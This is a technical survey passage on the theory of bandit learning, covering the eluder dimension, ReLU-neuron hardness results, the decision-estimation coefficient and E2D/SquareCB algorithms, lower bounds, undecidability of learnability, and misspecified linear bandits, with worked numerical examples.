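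Two unit vectors at distance δ have inner product 1 − δ²/2, so the tops must be at least √(2ε) apart. Roughly (1/δ)^d points fit on the sphere if they are all at least δ apart, because volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of length. Setting δ = √(2ε) gives about (1/(2ε))^(d/2) hills. With ε = 0.1, that is about 3,000 hills for ten inputs and 9 × 10³⁴ for a hundred.

Dong and colleagues state a faster growth rate of order (1/ε)^(d−1). But they space the tops only ε apart in their proof, and hills that close together overlap, so the argument supports only about half that exponent. The growth is exponential in d with either exponent.

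### A large offset turns the problem into a needle search

A large eluder dimension need not mean a hard problem, but with a large offset the problem really is hard. Suppose θ has length 1 and b = 0.5. The neuron then gives a positive reward only for actions within 60 degrees of θ. In three dimensions this cap covers a quarter of the sphere. In high dimensions, almost every point of the sphere is nearly perpendicular to θ, and the cap's share of the surface is at most

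exp(−d·b²/2)

To see why, join every point of the cap to the centre of the unit ball. The resulting cone takes up the same fraction of the ball's volume as the cap takes up of its surface. If b is at most about 0.7, the cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − b²). The smaller ball has (1 − b²)^(d/2) times the volume of the unit ball, which is at most exp(−d·b²/2) times.

| Inputs d | Bound for b = 0.5 | Actual share of the sphere |
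|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ | 10⁻⁶⁴ |

No algorithm can avoid this. Suppose θ is equally likely to point in any direction. Until the learner sees a positive reward, every trial returns zero, so its choices cannot depend on θ. After n trials, the chance that any of them has landed in the cap is at most n times the cap's share. With 100 inputs, the bound on that share implies that the learner needs at least 134,000 trials for an even chance of success, and using the actual share raises this minimum to about 10 million. With 1,000 inputs, the bound gives a minimum of about 10⁵⁴ trials.

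Learning is easy once a trial lands in the cap, because the reward is linear there. Without noise, d + 1 suitable trials inside the cap determine all the weights and the offset. As in the needle example, however, the learner cannot count on landing a trial there. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) uses the same family of neurons with noisy rewards, which are +1 or −1 at random with the neuron's output as their average. Outside the cap, +1 and −1 are equally likely, so the rewards give no information about θ.

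The difficulty depends on the ratio of the offset to 1/√d. With 100 inputs and an offset of 0.1, the cap covers about 16 per cent of the sphere, so a few random trials will probably be enough to find it.

### Without an offset, the dimension misleads

A neuron without an offset gives a positive reward on half the sphere, so a random trial finds the rewarding side half the time. Foster and Rakhlin report that its eluder dimension can still be of order e^d. There is still a long sequence of actions whose rewards can't be predicted from earlier trials, because all these actions can lie on a slice of the sphere where the last coordinate is constant. The weight on that coordinate then acts as an offset, and the other d − 1 coordinates leave room for many small regions of positive reward.

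A learner that can try actions outside the slice can find the weights easily, because relu(z) − relu(−z) = z for any number z. If it tries an action a and its opposite −a, the difference between the two rewards is ⟨θ, a⟩, which is linear in a. Without noise, d such pairs are enough to find all the weights, which means 200 trials for 100 inputs. With noise, the learner can run an ordinary linear regression on the differences. But if only the actions in the slice were available, the learner would be searching for a needle again, so the difficulty depends as much on the set of available actions as on the formula for the reward.

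Foster and Rakhlin make the same point with the reward 1 − relu(⟨θ, a⟩). This function is concave in the action, so it has no separate peaks and nearby improvements lead towards the best action. An algorithm that explicitly weighs the reward a trial is expected to lose against what the trial reveals has regret of order √T times a polynomial in d. Foster and Rakhlin call the eluder dimension "overly pessimistic" in this case.

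### Several neurons

With several neurons, pairs of opposite actions are no longer enough, because they reveal only the sum of the weight vectors. Xu, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks*, nevertheless achieve regret of order √T, up to logarithms, when the reward is the sum of k neurons:

f(a) = relu(⟨θ₁, a⟩) + … + relu(⟨θ_k, a⟩)

The algorithm first tries random actions and estimates the weights of each neuron. Once the estimates are good enough, they show which neurons are active at the best action. With this pattern of active neurons fixed, the reward is linear in dk features, so the second phase can use an optimistic linear algorithm. The estimates may have the wrong sign, but relu(z) = relu(−z) + z, so the resulting error is linear and the second phase corrects it.

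The proof assumes that the neurons have no offsets, that every weight vector has length 1 and that no two are nearly equal or opposite. It also assumes that each neuron has weight 1 in the sum and that every point of the sphere is available as an action. These are strong conditions, and the absence of offsets matters a great deal because it rules out the small caps. Xu and colleagues point out that the lower bounds of Dong and colleagues make some restrictions necessary.

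The random phase may also be extremely long. The estimates must be accurate to within half the distance between the best action and the nearest boundary where a neuron switches on. Xu and colleagues prove that this distance is never zero, but it can be small. A second version of their algorithm starts with a guess of the distance and keeps reducing the guess, so the learner need not know the distance in advance. Their bound on the estimation error after n trials shrinks only as n^(−1/8), so halving the bound takes 256 times as many trials. For two neurons, ten inputs and an error of 0.1, the bound requires about 10³⁷ random trials if its one unspecified constant is 1. A real learner may need far fewer, but the proof does not guarantee that.

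Earlier work had mostly approximated the network by a linear function of very many fixed features, a method called the neural tangent kernel. Without further assumptions, the best bound for this method that Xu and colleagues cite has the total loss over T rounds growing as T^((2d−1)/(2d)), where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs this is T^0.95, so cutting the bound on average loss per round to a tenth takes 10²⁰ times as many rounds.

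Separating exploration from optimisation may sometimes be necessary. Xu and colleagues cite *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023) for the result that certain nonlinear problems require two such phases, and that optimism applied directly to the reward is suboptimal for some of them. In a ridge bandit, the reward depends on the action only through one weighted sum, as it does for a single neuron.

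### Few features, many surprises, and the reverse

Li and colleagues compare the eluder dimension with a measure close to a parameter count. For a given link function, the generalized rank of a model class is the smallest number of features needed to write every function in the class as the link applied to a weighted sum of those features. The weights and features must have bounded length. For a ReLU neuron with an offset, the rank is at most d + 1, since one constant feature can carry the offset, but the eluder dimension is exponentially larger.

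Parity functions show the opposite gap, since their eluder dimension is small but their generalized rank is very large for every increasing link function. So neither a small generalized rank nor a small eluder dimension implies the other.

The bound for generalized linear models requires the slope of the link to stay above some positive constant. Under this condition, even a ReLU neuron with a single input and an offset needs infinitely many features to be written as a generalized linear model, so no choice of link and features brings it within the bound.

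### Star number and threshold dimension

For rewards with only two values, needle sequences and threshold sequences are the two basic sources of a large eluder dimension. Li and colleagues measure each source by its longest sequence, taken for the worst true function in the class:

- The star number is the largest m for which there are m actions and m functions such that each function differs from the truth on its own action and agrees with it on the other m − 1. A class of K needles has star number K − 1.
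- The threshold dimension is the largest m for which there are m actions in a fixed order and m functions such that the i-th function agrees with the truth before action i and differs from it on action i and all later ones. The class of thresholds for n doses of a drug has threshold dimension n.

The needles have a threshold dimension of 2 and the doses have a star number of 2, so neither measure alone accounts for the large eluder dimension of both classes. If M is the larger of the two measures for a given class, the eluder dimension is at least M and, by the Ramsey argument, at most 4^M, so it is finite exactly when both measures are finite. The eluder dimension can be exponentially larger than M, because for every N there is a class with eluder dimension N for which both measures are only of order log N.

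Both measures come from other parts of learning theory. The star number determines how many labels a learner needs if it can choose which examples to label. A learner can predict yes-or-no labels with finitely many mistakes, whatever order the examples arrive in, if and only if the threshold dimension is finite.

The hills on the sphere also form a star, since no hill reaches the top of another. But the upper bound of 4^M does not extend to rewards with many values, at least not with the definitions that Li and colleagues try. Suppose the true reward is always zero and there are N functions, each of which is zero before its own action, just above ε on that action and 0.99ε on all later ones. The eluder dimension at scale ε is N, while the star number is 2 and the threshold dimension is 1. The functions resemble thresholds, but their values on later actions are just below ε.

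*Sign-Rank, Index, and List Replicability* (Blondal, Hatami and colleagues, 2026) gives another description of the eluder dimension for finite classes of yes-or-no functions. Each group of functions from the class has a record, which lists the values on which they all agree and leaves a blank wherever they differ. Adding functions to the group can only add blanks. The height of the class is the length of the longest chain of records in which each has more blanks than the one before, and it equals the eluder dimension plus one. With three needles, for example, the record of a single function has no blanks, the record of two has two, and the record of all three has three, so the height is 3 and the eluder dimension is 2. Read in reverse, the chain follows a learner that settles more values as it rules out functions.

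The same work disproves a conjecture of Li and colleagues that some yes-or-no classes with a constant eluder dimension need arbitrarily many features. Blondal and colleagues prove that the star number alone limits the number of features needed to express a finite class through the sign of a weighted sum. A finite class with a small eluder dimension therefore has a linear description with a limited number of features. However, the limit grows as a double exponential of the star number, so it does not rule out gaps as large as the one for parity functions.

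### Settling for a local maximum

If no algorithm can find the best action in a reasonable number of trials, Dong and colleagues propose looking for an approximate local maximum instead. This is an action where the reward has almost no slope and does not curve upwards noticeably in any direction.

They first show how badly optimism can do when the truth is simple. Their reward functions are a linear part plus a possible hill:

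f(a) = ⟨θ₁, a⟩/64 + α·relu(⟨θ₂, a⟩ − 31/32)

The true α is 0, so there is no hill and the best reward is 1/64. But a hill could add up to 1/32, so an optimistic learner keeps trying places where one might still be. Each failure rules out only the hills close to the action it tried. With d inputs, the number of trials grows at least in proportion to 2^d, which is about a million when d is 20. A learner that knew the reward was linear would need 20 trials without noise. Only an exhaustive search could rule out a hill, so the optimistic learner is not making a mistake, but that guarantee takes too many trials.

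The alternative algorithm, ViOlin, repeatedly fits a model to the data and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. An ordinary greedy learner can get stuck doing this, so ViOlin also measures the slope and curvature of the true reward at its previous action, by trying actions very close to it, and fits the model to those measurements too. If the previous action is not near a local maximum, the true reward rises in some direction. An accurate model captures this rise, so the next action is better.

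For two-layer networks with smooth units, the bound on regret against the worst approximate local maximum grows as T^(3/4) and depends on the number of inputs only through logarithms. In general, the bound depends on how well the model class can fit random noise in sequence, a measure that can be moderate even when the eluder dimension is exponential.

The learner gives up any assurance about the best action. In the needle problem, every point in the flat region has zero slope and zero curvature, so it counts as a local maximum. A learner could stay there forever, earn no reward and still meet the goal. The goal is useful only if the local maxima are good. For linear and logistic rewards, and for some networks with concave output, every local maximum is also a global one, so the guarantee covers the best action. Even then the guarantee is weak. For a finite class of linear functions, the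 regret bound grows as T^(15/16), so reducing the bound on average regret to a tenth takes 10¹⁶ times as many rounds.

ViOlin also needs smooth rewards without noise. Dong and colleagues prove that with Gaussian noise, finding even a local maximum can require on the order of d trials for a class of only d linear functions. The learner must also be able to make tiny changes to its actions, which is possible when the action is a dose but not when it is a sentence.

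### What this means for neural reward models

A neural reward model is a network that predicts the reward of an action, such as the score of an answer. It can have a very large eluder dimension even with few parameters. A linear model with 100 inputs and an offset has 101 parameters and, by the explicit bound of Li and colleagues, an eluder dimension of at most about 4,700 at a scale of 0.1. A single ReLU neuron with the same number of parameters and the same limit on their size has an eluder dimension of at least 9 × 10³⁴. Any larger network that can reproduce such a neuron has an eluder dimension at least as large.

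The problem remains when the units have no flat part. A leaky ReLU returns z for positive z and cz for negative z, with c between 0 and 1, so it is never flat. But leaky(z) + c·leaky(−z) is zero for negative z and proportional to z for positive z, so two leaky units can be combined to make an ordinary ReLU. Dong and colleagues note that their lower bound on the eluder dimension therefore also holds for two-layer leaky networks, and they conjecture that their hardness results extend to a broader set of units when the networks have more layers.

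The parameter count still helps bound the number of examples a network needs to predict well on actions like those it has seen. But a learner looking for the best action also has to rely on the network's predictions for actions unlike any it has tried. How far it can rely on them depends on whether the true reward has isolated peaks and on which actions the learner can take, and the network's size determines neither.

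## The decision-estimation coefficient: the cost no learner can avoid

A large eluder dimension may mean that a problem is hard, or only that optimism is a poor way to solve it. The earlier example with two treatments is the second case. For each type of patient, one false function predicts a higher reward from the alternative treatment, which actually gives 0 while the other treatment gives 1/2. Suppose there are a million types and a clinic sees 10,000 patients, all of different types. An optimistic learner gives all of them the alternative and loses 5,000 points.

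The √(KT log |F|) guarantee of the best general methods is about 530 here before constants. Foster and Rakhlin obtain this guarantee with inverse gap weighting, a rule simple enough to follow by hand. The learner first predicts rewards by averaging all the functions in F, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far. For a new type of patient, only one function in a million favours the alternative, so the predictions are almost exactly 1/2 and 0. The learner then picks each action a with probability

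p(a) = 1 / (λ + s·gap(a))

where gap(a) is the highest prediction minus the prediction for a, s sets how strongly the learner favours high predictions, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With s = 54, a value explained below, the alternative has a probability of 3.6 per cent. The learner tries it on about 360 patients and loses about 180 points.

These trials guard against a wrong estimate. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how much such protection must cost.

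### A game between learner and nature

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* introduced the coefficient, or DEC, in 2021 as the value of a game. The learner has an estimate f̂ of the reward function and chooses a probability distribution p over actions. Nature then chooses the function f in F that is worst for the learner. For problems where the learner sees only rewards, Foster and Rakhlin define the DEC as

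dec_γ(F, f̂) = min_p max_{f∈F} E_{a∼p}[ max_{a′} f(a′) − f(a) − γ(f(a) − f̂(a))² ]

The difference max f(a′) − f(a) is the reward the learner loses if f is the true reward function. The squared term offsets this loss by the information gained. If f differs from f̂ on the actions the learner tries, the learner will see the difference in the rewards and improve its estimate. The worst-case f is therefore one under which p loses a lot of reward even though f and f̂ nearly agree on the actions p is likely to select.

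The number γ sets how much lost reward a given amount of information offsets. With γ = 100, an error of 0.1 in the estimate offsets one full point of lost reward, because the error is squared to give 0.01 and then multiplied by γ. A larger γ makes the game easier for the learner, but it also gives estimation errors more weight in the regret bound. When dec_γ(F) is written without an estimate, it means the worst case over all f̂ that are averages of functions in F.

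The needle problem shows how the credit can fail to help. Let f̂ be the plain average of the K needle functions. The learner can do no better than choose uniformly, and the value of the game is

((K − 1)/2K) × (1 − γ/2K)

With 2²⁰ actions, or about a million, and γ = 1,000, this is 0.4998, while a learner that guesses blindly loses about half a point per round. The credit for information is almost nothing because a trial will almost certainly miss the needle, wherever it is.

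### Solving the game for unrelated actions

If the K actions have nothing in common, nature can set each reward separately, and the game has an exact solution.

1. Fix p and suppose nature wants action a⋆ to be the best. Setting derivatives to zero shows that nature should put every other reward 1/(2γ) below its estimate and raise the reward of a⋆ by (1/p(a⋆) − 1)/(2γ). The less often the learner tries an action, the further nature can raise its reward at little cost in credit.
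2. With these choices, the payoff to nature is f̂(a⋆) − Σₐ p(a)f̂(a) + (1/p(a⋆) − 1)/(4γ).
3. Average this payoff over a⋆ drawn from p. The estimates cancel, and the rest adds up to (K − 1)/(4γ). Nature picks the a⋆ with the highest payoff, which is at least the average, so no p can push the value below (K − 1)/(4γ).
4. The learner reaches this value by making the payoff equal for every a⋆. That requires 1/p(a) = λ + 4γ·gap(a), which is inverse gap weighting with s = 4γ.

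The DEC of K unrelated actions is therefore (K − 1)/(4γ), or of order K/γ. The derivation also shows why the rule can try an action less often when its estimate is lower. Such an action can be the best one only if its estimate is badly wrong, and a few trials are enough to reveal a large error.

### From estimates to decisions

The Estimation-to-Decisions algorithm, or E2D, plays this game in every round:

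1. Compute an estimate f̂ₜ of the reward function from all the data so far.
2. Find the distribution pₜ that solves the game for f̂ₜ.
3. Draw an action from pₜ and observe its reward.

Let Est be the expected squared error of the estimate on the action taken, summed over all rounds. Foster and Rakhlin prove that

Regret(T) ≤ dec_γ(F)·T + γ·Est

The proof takes two lines. The true function f⋆ belongs to F, so it is one of nature's options in every round, and the expected loss minus γ times the expected squared error is at most dec_γ(F). Summing over T rounds gives the bound. For a finite class, weighted averaging keeps Est to order log(|F|/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The bound holds even if the estimate is very wrong about actions the learner never takes.

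With contexts, the learner plays the game for the current context, so the bound does not depend on the number of contexts. In the clinic, K is 2, T is 10,000 and ln |F| is about 13.8. If Est is also 13.8, the bound is smallest at γ ≈ 13.5, which gives the s = 4γ ≈ 54 used above.

When there are contexts and a finite set of actions, the algorithm is called SquareCB. Foster and Rakhlin report that it is included in Vowpal Wabbit, the engine behind Azure Personalizer, and in Meta's Pearl library. They also list Uber, Adyen and Expedia among the documented users of SquareCB or its weighting rule.

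### Linear rewards and effective dimension

When rewards are linear in d features, nature cannot raise one neglected action without changing others too. Let Σ be the average of φ(a)φ(a)ᵀ when the learner draws a from p. If two linear functions have a root-mean-square difference of r on the learner's actions, they can differ on any other action by at most

r × √(φ(a)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(a))

The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, a classical result on the design of experiments, guarantees a distribution for which φ(a)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(a) is at most d for every action, however many there are. For K unrelated actions, each with its own feature, the smallest possible bound is K, and trying the actions uniformly at random achieves it.

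Trying actions from this distribution in every round would lose reward, because the distribution does not depend on the estimates. Foster and Rakhlin therefore shrink the features of actions with large gaps before computing the design. They then put half of the initial weight on the action with the highest estimate, and finally weight by inverse gaps. The resulting DEC is of order d/γ, and no distribution improves on that order. With the best γ, regret is of order √(dT log |F|).

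In general, if the DEC is at most D/γ, the regret is of order √(DT log |F|). Here D is an effective dimension that measures how much exploring the class requires, and log |F| measures how hard it is to estimate a function in it. The DEC is at most of order 1/γ times the eluder dimension, up to logarithms and a small error for the scale. It can be far smaller, as it is for the concave ReLU rewards, where the eluder dimension overstates how hard they are to learn.

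Some classes have no finite D. Suppose actions are points in an m-dimensional space, and the learner knows only that nearby actions have similar rewards. The DEC then falls only as γ^(−1/(m+1)), and regret grows as T^((m+1)/(m+2)). With ten dimensions, cutting the average loss to a tenth takes 10¹² times as many rounds, and no algorithm has a better rate.

### A hidden code

The most useful actions to try are sometimes ones that are sure to give a low reward. Foster and Rakhlin give an example, adapted from work by Amin and colleagues and by Jun and Zhang. It has 2²⁰ ordinary actions, numbered in binary, of which one gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 1/2. It also has 20 code actions. The i-th code action gives a reward of −1 if the i-th binary digit of the best action's number is 1, and 0 if it is 0.

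Without noise, a learner can try each code action once, read off the number and take the best action from then on. It loses at most 2 points on each code action, or 40 in all. A learner that searches the ordinary actions one by one needs about half a million trials on average and loses about 262,000 points.

An optimistic learner never tries a code action, because a code action's reward can be at most 0 and every ordinary action's reward is at least 1/2. Thompson sampling never tries one either, because no code action is the best action under any function in the class. So both learners search for the needle as if the code actions did not exist.

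If the noise in rewards has a standard deviation of 1, trying each code action about 45 times reveals all 20 digits with 99 per cent confidence. The learner loses at most 1,800 points, however many rounds follow.

The DEC accounts for the code. Suppose the learner tries a random code action with probability 40/γ and otherwise takes the best action under its estimate f̂. If f̂ is right about the best action, the expected loss is at most 80/γ. If it is wrong, at least one digit differs, and a random code action reveals the difference with probability at least 1/20. The expected credit is then at least γ × (40/γ)/20 = 2, which is enough to offset the largest possible loss. So the DEC is at most 80/γ when f̂ is a function in F, and Foster and Rakhlin obtain a bound of the same order when f̂ is an average. At γ = 1,000 the bound of 80/γ is 0.08, compared with 0.4998 for the same needles without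 a code.

Actions of this kind also occur outside constructed examples. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation*, discuss a spam filter that can deliver an email, discard it as spam or ask the recipient. A wrong decision has a loss of 1 and asking has a loss of c, but only asking reveals the true label. If c is more than 1/2, asking is never the best choice for any single email, since tossing a coin has an average loss of 1/2, but the filter must still ask sometimes to learn. Under the classification the paper uses, regret grows as T^(2/3) in this case. When c is below 1/2, it grows as √T, because asking is then the best choice for doubtful emails.

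Their other example is a service that can answer a prompt with a cheap language model or pay for a stronger one. Serving the cheap model's answer does not reveal whether it was right. An exploration rule based on inverse gap weighting outperformed earlier methods on this task and on a synthetic version of the label-asking problem.

### Lower bounds for every learner

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* also proved that the DEC gives a lower bound on any learner's regret. Foster, Golowich and Han tightened this bound in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023).

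Lower bounds need a finer measure of information than squared differences in average reward, because the shape of the noise can also reveal the best action. Suppose K actions have normally distributed rewards with mean 1/2, except for the best one, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. A normal draw is practically never exactly 0 or 1, so a single trial of the best action identifies it. Regret is then of order K, up to logarithmic factors, and does not grow with √T. The general DEC therefore uses the squared Hellinger distance between complete distributions of outcomes, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that do not overlap.

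The 2023 version also replaces the credit with a strict limit. The constrained DEC is

dec^c_ε = min_p max_M { expected loss of p under M, where the average squared distance between M and the estimate is at most ε² }

Here M is a model, meaning a full description of how rewards arise, and the average is over actions drawn from p. The definition again takes the worst case over estimates. T rounds of data cannot reliably separate two models whose average squared distance is much less than 1/T, so the natural choice for ε is about 1/√T. In the form that Foster and Rakhlin give, for rewards between 0 and 1, every algorithm faces some model in the class under which

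expected regret ≥ (T/8) × (dec^c_ε − 6ε − 1/T), with ε = 1/(24√T)

The main idea of the proof is to run the algorithm on a reference model and record how often it takes each action. These frequencies determine its expected regret and how much it can learn about any alternative model. The next step is to choose an alternative that looks almost the same as the reference on the actions the algorithm takes, but where taking actions with the same frequencies loses a lot of reward. Since the algorithm can hardly distinguish the two models, it chooses actions similarly under both and has high regret under at least one.

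Consider K unrelated actions, each with an average reward of 1/2 and normal noise in the reference model. Every algorithm has some action that it takes in at most 1/K of the rounds. An alternative model can have an average reward for that action that is higher by ε√(2K) and still stay within the information limit. With ε near 1/√T, the learner loses about √(K/T) in reward per round, or √(KT) in total.

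| Rewards | DEC, up to constants and logarithms | Lower bound on regret from the DEC | Optimal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| K unrelated actions | K/γ | √(KT) | √(KT) |
| Linear in d features | d/γ | √(dT) | d√T |
| Similar for nearby actions, m dimensions | γ^(−1/(m+1)) | T^((m+1)/(m+2)) | T^((m+1)/(m+2)) |

For most classes that Foster and Rakhlin discuss, the strict-limit and credit versions lead to similar bounds. In an exception they describe, one of T² actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 1/2. An additional action gives no reward, but reveals the best action with probability 1/√T. If T is 100 million rounds, a learner that repeats the revealing action until it succeeds needs about 10,000 attempts and loses about 10,000 points. The bound from the credit version cannot be better than order T^(3/4), which is a million here. The strict-limit version gives a bound of √T up to logarithms,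 which matches this strategy.

### The remaining gap is the cost of estimation

The upper and lower bounds for the constrained DEC have nearly the same form. The lower bound takes the constrained DEC at ε² of order 1/T, and the upper bound takes it at ε² of order log(|F|/δ)/T. The factor log |F| comes from estimating the reward function and does not appear in the lower bound.

For linear rewards with d features, the logarithm of the covering number is of order d, so the upper bound on E2D's regret is about d√T, which is optimal. The DEC alone gives a lower bound of only √(dT), which is ten times smaller when there are 100 features.

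For other classes, the lower bound is right and the upper bound is loose. One example is ridge bandits, in which the reward depends on a single weighted sum. Suppose the actions a and weights θ are vectors of length 1, the reward is ⟨θ, a⟩³, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With d = 100 inputs, a random action typically has an inner product of about 1/√d = 0.1 with θ, so its reward is about 0.001. Distinguishing that from zero takes about d³ trials, or a million. The DEC gives a lower bound of the same order. But the estimation factor is of order d, so the guarantee for E2D isn't useful until about d⁴ trials, or 100 million.

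A learner can manage with about d³ trials by improving its action step by step. If its current action has inner product x with θ, the reward changes at a rate of 3x² as x increases. Testing whether to move in a new direction then takes about d/(9x⁴) trials. After k successful moves, x² is about k/d, so the next test takes about d³/(9k²) trials. The number of trials per test falls so quickly that the total is still of order d³, and the early tests account for most of it.

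*Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* makes this kind of argument rigorous by using differential equations to track the learner's progress. It proves that algorithms learning only through a regression routine are suboptimal here, as optimistic algorithms are. So the gap partly reflects a real weakness of E2D, which requires an accurate estimate of the reward function when a good direction would be enough.

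The estimation term is necessary for some classes, so no general argument can remove it. Foster and Rakhlin report that Chen and colleagues have closed the gap up to polynomial factors for convex classes, which contain every average of their members, and have identified obstacles to going further.

### When learnability is undecidable

In *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable*, Hanneke and Yang (2023) proved that no theory can provide a test that determines, for every class of reward functions, whether a learner can find a nearly optimal action in a bounded number of trials. They constructed a class for which the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute that a bandit learner succeeds. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* establishes a different limit, because its result about combinatorial dimensions applies even to finite classes, which are always learnable.

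The undecidable class has rewards without noise. Hanneke and Wang (2024), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits*, showed that the difficulty disappears when the class allows arbitrary noise. Such a class is learnable if and only if, for every required accuracy, a distribution over actions can be fixed in advance so that an action drawn from it is nearly optimal with probability above a positive constant v, whichever reward function in the class is the true one.

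The condition is sufficient because a learner that draws a few times 1/v actions will probably include a good one, and can identify it by trying each action repeatedly. But v does not determine how many trials the best learner needs. With K ordinary actions, v is 1/K both for the plain needle problem and for needles with a hidden code. The plain problem takes about K trials, while the code reduces this to about log₂ K, apart from repetitions to average out noise. The criterion therefore determines whether learning is possible, but the DEC is still needed to estimate how many trials it takes. Hanneke and Wang also propose a variant of the DEC that gives the same answer about learnability.

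### Related measures and what they bound

The information ratio, which Russo and Van Roy developed for learners with prior beliefs, is the squared expected loss in a round divided by the information the round yields about which action is best. If the ratio never exceeds Γ, the regret averaged over the prior is at most √(ΓT log K). A bounded ratio also bounds the DEC if both measure information in the same way, because a learner that gains information I in a round has an expected loss of at most √(ΓI), and √(ΓI) − γI is at most Γ/(4γ).

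This link turns an average-case result into a worst-case one. For finite classes, the game has the same value if nature must first announce its prior, the probabilities with which it will choose f. So bounding the DEC only requires a good strategy for a learner that knows the prior. For K unrelated actions, Thompson sampling is such a strategy, and analyzing it shows that the DEC is at most K/(4γ).

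The sequential extrapolation coefficient, or SEC, is closer to the eluder dimension. For each round, it divides the squared error of a function on the new choice by the sum of its squared errors on all earlier choices. It adds up these ratios over a run and takes the largest possible total. If the SEC is small, functions that fit the earlier choices cannot keep making large errors on new ones. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, call it a passive measure because it takes the sequence of choices as given and leaves out the learner's ability to pick informative actions. They give an example in which the SEC alone may not show whether efficient learning is possible.

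Qin and Zhang introduce the decision-offline estimation coefficient, or DOEC, for learners that fit their reward model only occasionally, on a batch of past data. Their algorithm weighs the estimated loss of a distribution p against how well p covers the alternatives. For a benchmark action b and a small constant ε, coverage is the largest value, over pairs of functions g and g′ in the class, of

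(g(b) − g′(b))² / (ε + E_{a∼p}[(g(a) − g′(a))²])

A small value means that functions that agree on the learner's own actions must also agree on b. Any distribution that gives a small DOEC also gives a small DEC, up to lower-order terms, so a small DOEC is the stronger requirement. In return, the learner needs only about log T regressions over T rounds, or about log log T if it knows T in advance. If each batch is twice as long as the last, a million rounds take about 20 regressions instead of a million updates. The guarantee requires contexts drawn independently from a fixed distribution, whereas SquareCB allows any sequence of contexts.

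| Measure | What it bounds | Which learners the bound covers |
|---|---|---|
| Eluder dimension | Number of rounds in which a function that fits the past can be far off | Optimistic learners |
| SEC | Total error on new choices, relative to error on earlier ones | Mainly optimistic learners |
| Information ratio | Squared loss per unit of information | Learners with a correct prior, on average |
| DEC | Loss per round after credit for information | E2D from above, every learner from below |
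| DOEC | Estimated loss plus a penalty for poor coverage | Learners that refit in a few batches |

### Algorithms for millions of actions

These bounds count trials, not computing time. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that solving the E2D game directly is intractable in general. The payoff is linear in the learner's probabilities but not concave in nature's choices, so finding the worst function can be extremely hard. But the regret proof does not need an exact solution. Any distribution that keeps nature's payoff below a known limit gives a regret bound with that limit in place of the DEC. Practical algorithms look for distributions that are easy to compute and nearly as good as the exact solution.

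In 2022, Zhu and colleagues did this for large action spaces where, once the context is fixed, rewards are linear in d known action features. The weights on the features may depend on the context in a complicated way, such as through a neural network. Computing the ideal experimental design over millions of actions would be slow, so their algorithm, SpannerIGW, uses a barycentric spanner. This is a set of d actions whose features can be combined to give the features of any other action, with coefficients between −1 and 1 or slightly outside that range. The algorithm explores mainly among these d actions and the action with the highest estimated reward, with probabilities that depend on how far each action's estimate falls below the highest.

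The shortcut increases the guaranteed regret by a factor of about √d, or ten for 100 features, but the guarantee still does not depend on the number of actions. The increase arises because, when the learner tries the d spanner actions equally often, φ(a)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(a) equals d times the sum of the squared coefficients. This can be as large as d², whereas the ideal design keeps it to at most d.

To find the spanner and the action with the highest estimated reward, SpannerIGW needs a search routine that returns the action whose features best match a given vector. With such a routine, the algorithm's running time and memory do not depend on the number of actions either. The largest experiment used an Amazon dataset with about 2.8 million product labels as actions, an unusually large number in 2022 for an algorithm with a regret guarantee. Across the experiments, the method typically did better than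 standard baselines.

Zhu and Mineiro later removed the need for linear structure by using smoothed regret, which compares the learner with a less demanding benchmark. Qin and Zhang cut the number of regressions to about log T in two cases: smoothed regret, and rewards given by a linear function passed through a known link function whose slope is never close to zero. In the second case, their regret bound again depends on the number of features, not the number of actions. Their main results assume that the model class contains the true reward function, but they also extend the analysis to cases where it doesn't.

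## When the true reward lies outside the model class

All the regret bounds so far assume realizability, meaning that the true reward function f⋆ belongs to the model class F. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, call this the "elephant in the room" of bandit theory, because it never holds exactly in practice. A weaker assumption is that the class comes close to the truth. Its uniform misspecification is at most ε if some function f in F satisfies

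|f(a) − f⋆(a)| ≤ ε for every action a

If the true reward is within ε of a linear function of d features, a learner can still fall short of the best reward by about ε√d, and reducing this loss further can take exponentially many trials.

### How a small error can hide a needle

At most d directions in d-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular to one another. If the angles may deviate slightly from 90 degrees, the number of possible directions grows exponentially with d. The inner product of two random unit vectors is a sum of d small terms with random signs, so it is typically only about 1/√d, and much larger values are extremely rare. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, use the fact that K unit vectors can have pairwise inner products between −ε and ε whenever

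d ≥ 8 ln K / ε²

For a million actions and ε = 0.1, about 11,000 features are enough. Squaring the number of actions to 10¹² only doubles the number of features.

Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0. If the weight vector θ equals the features of the rewarding action, the linear prediction is 1 for that action and between −0.1 and 0.1 for every other action. The linear class therefore contains a function that is within 0.1 of the true reward for every action. But the same features work whichever action is rewarding, so they don't help the learner find it, and the search takes about half a million trials on average. If the rewards were exactly linear, 11,000 noiseless trials would be enough to find the best action.

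In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) first used this construction for tasks with H successive choices between left and right, where only one of the roughly 2ᴴ endpoints gives a reward. They prove that a learner can need exponentially many attempts even if it knows where every choice leads. A random feature map almost always produces such a hard case.

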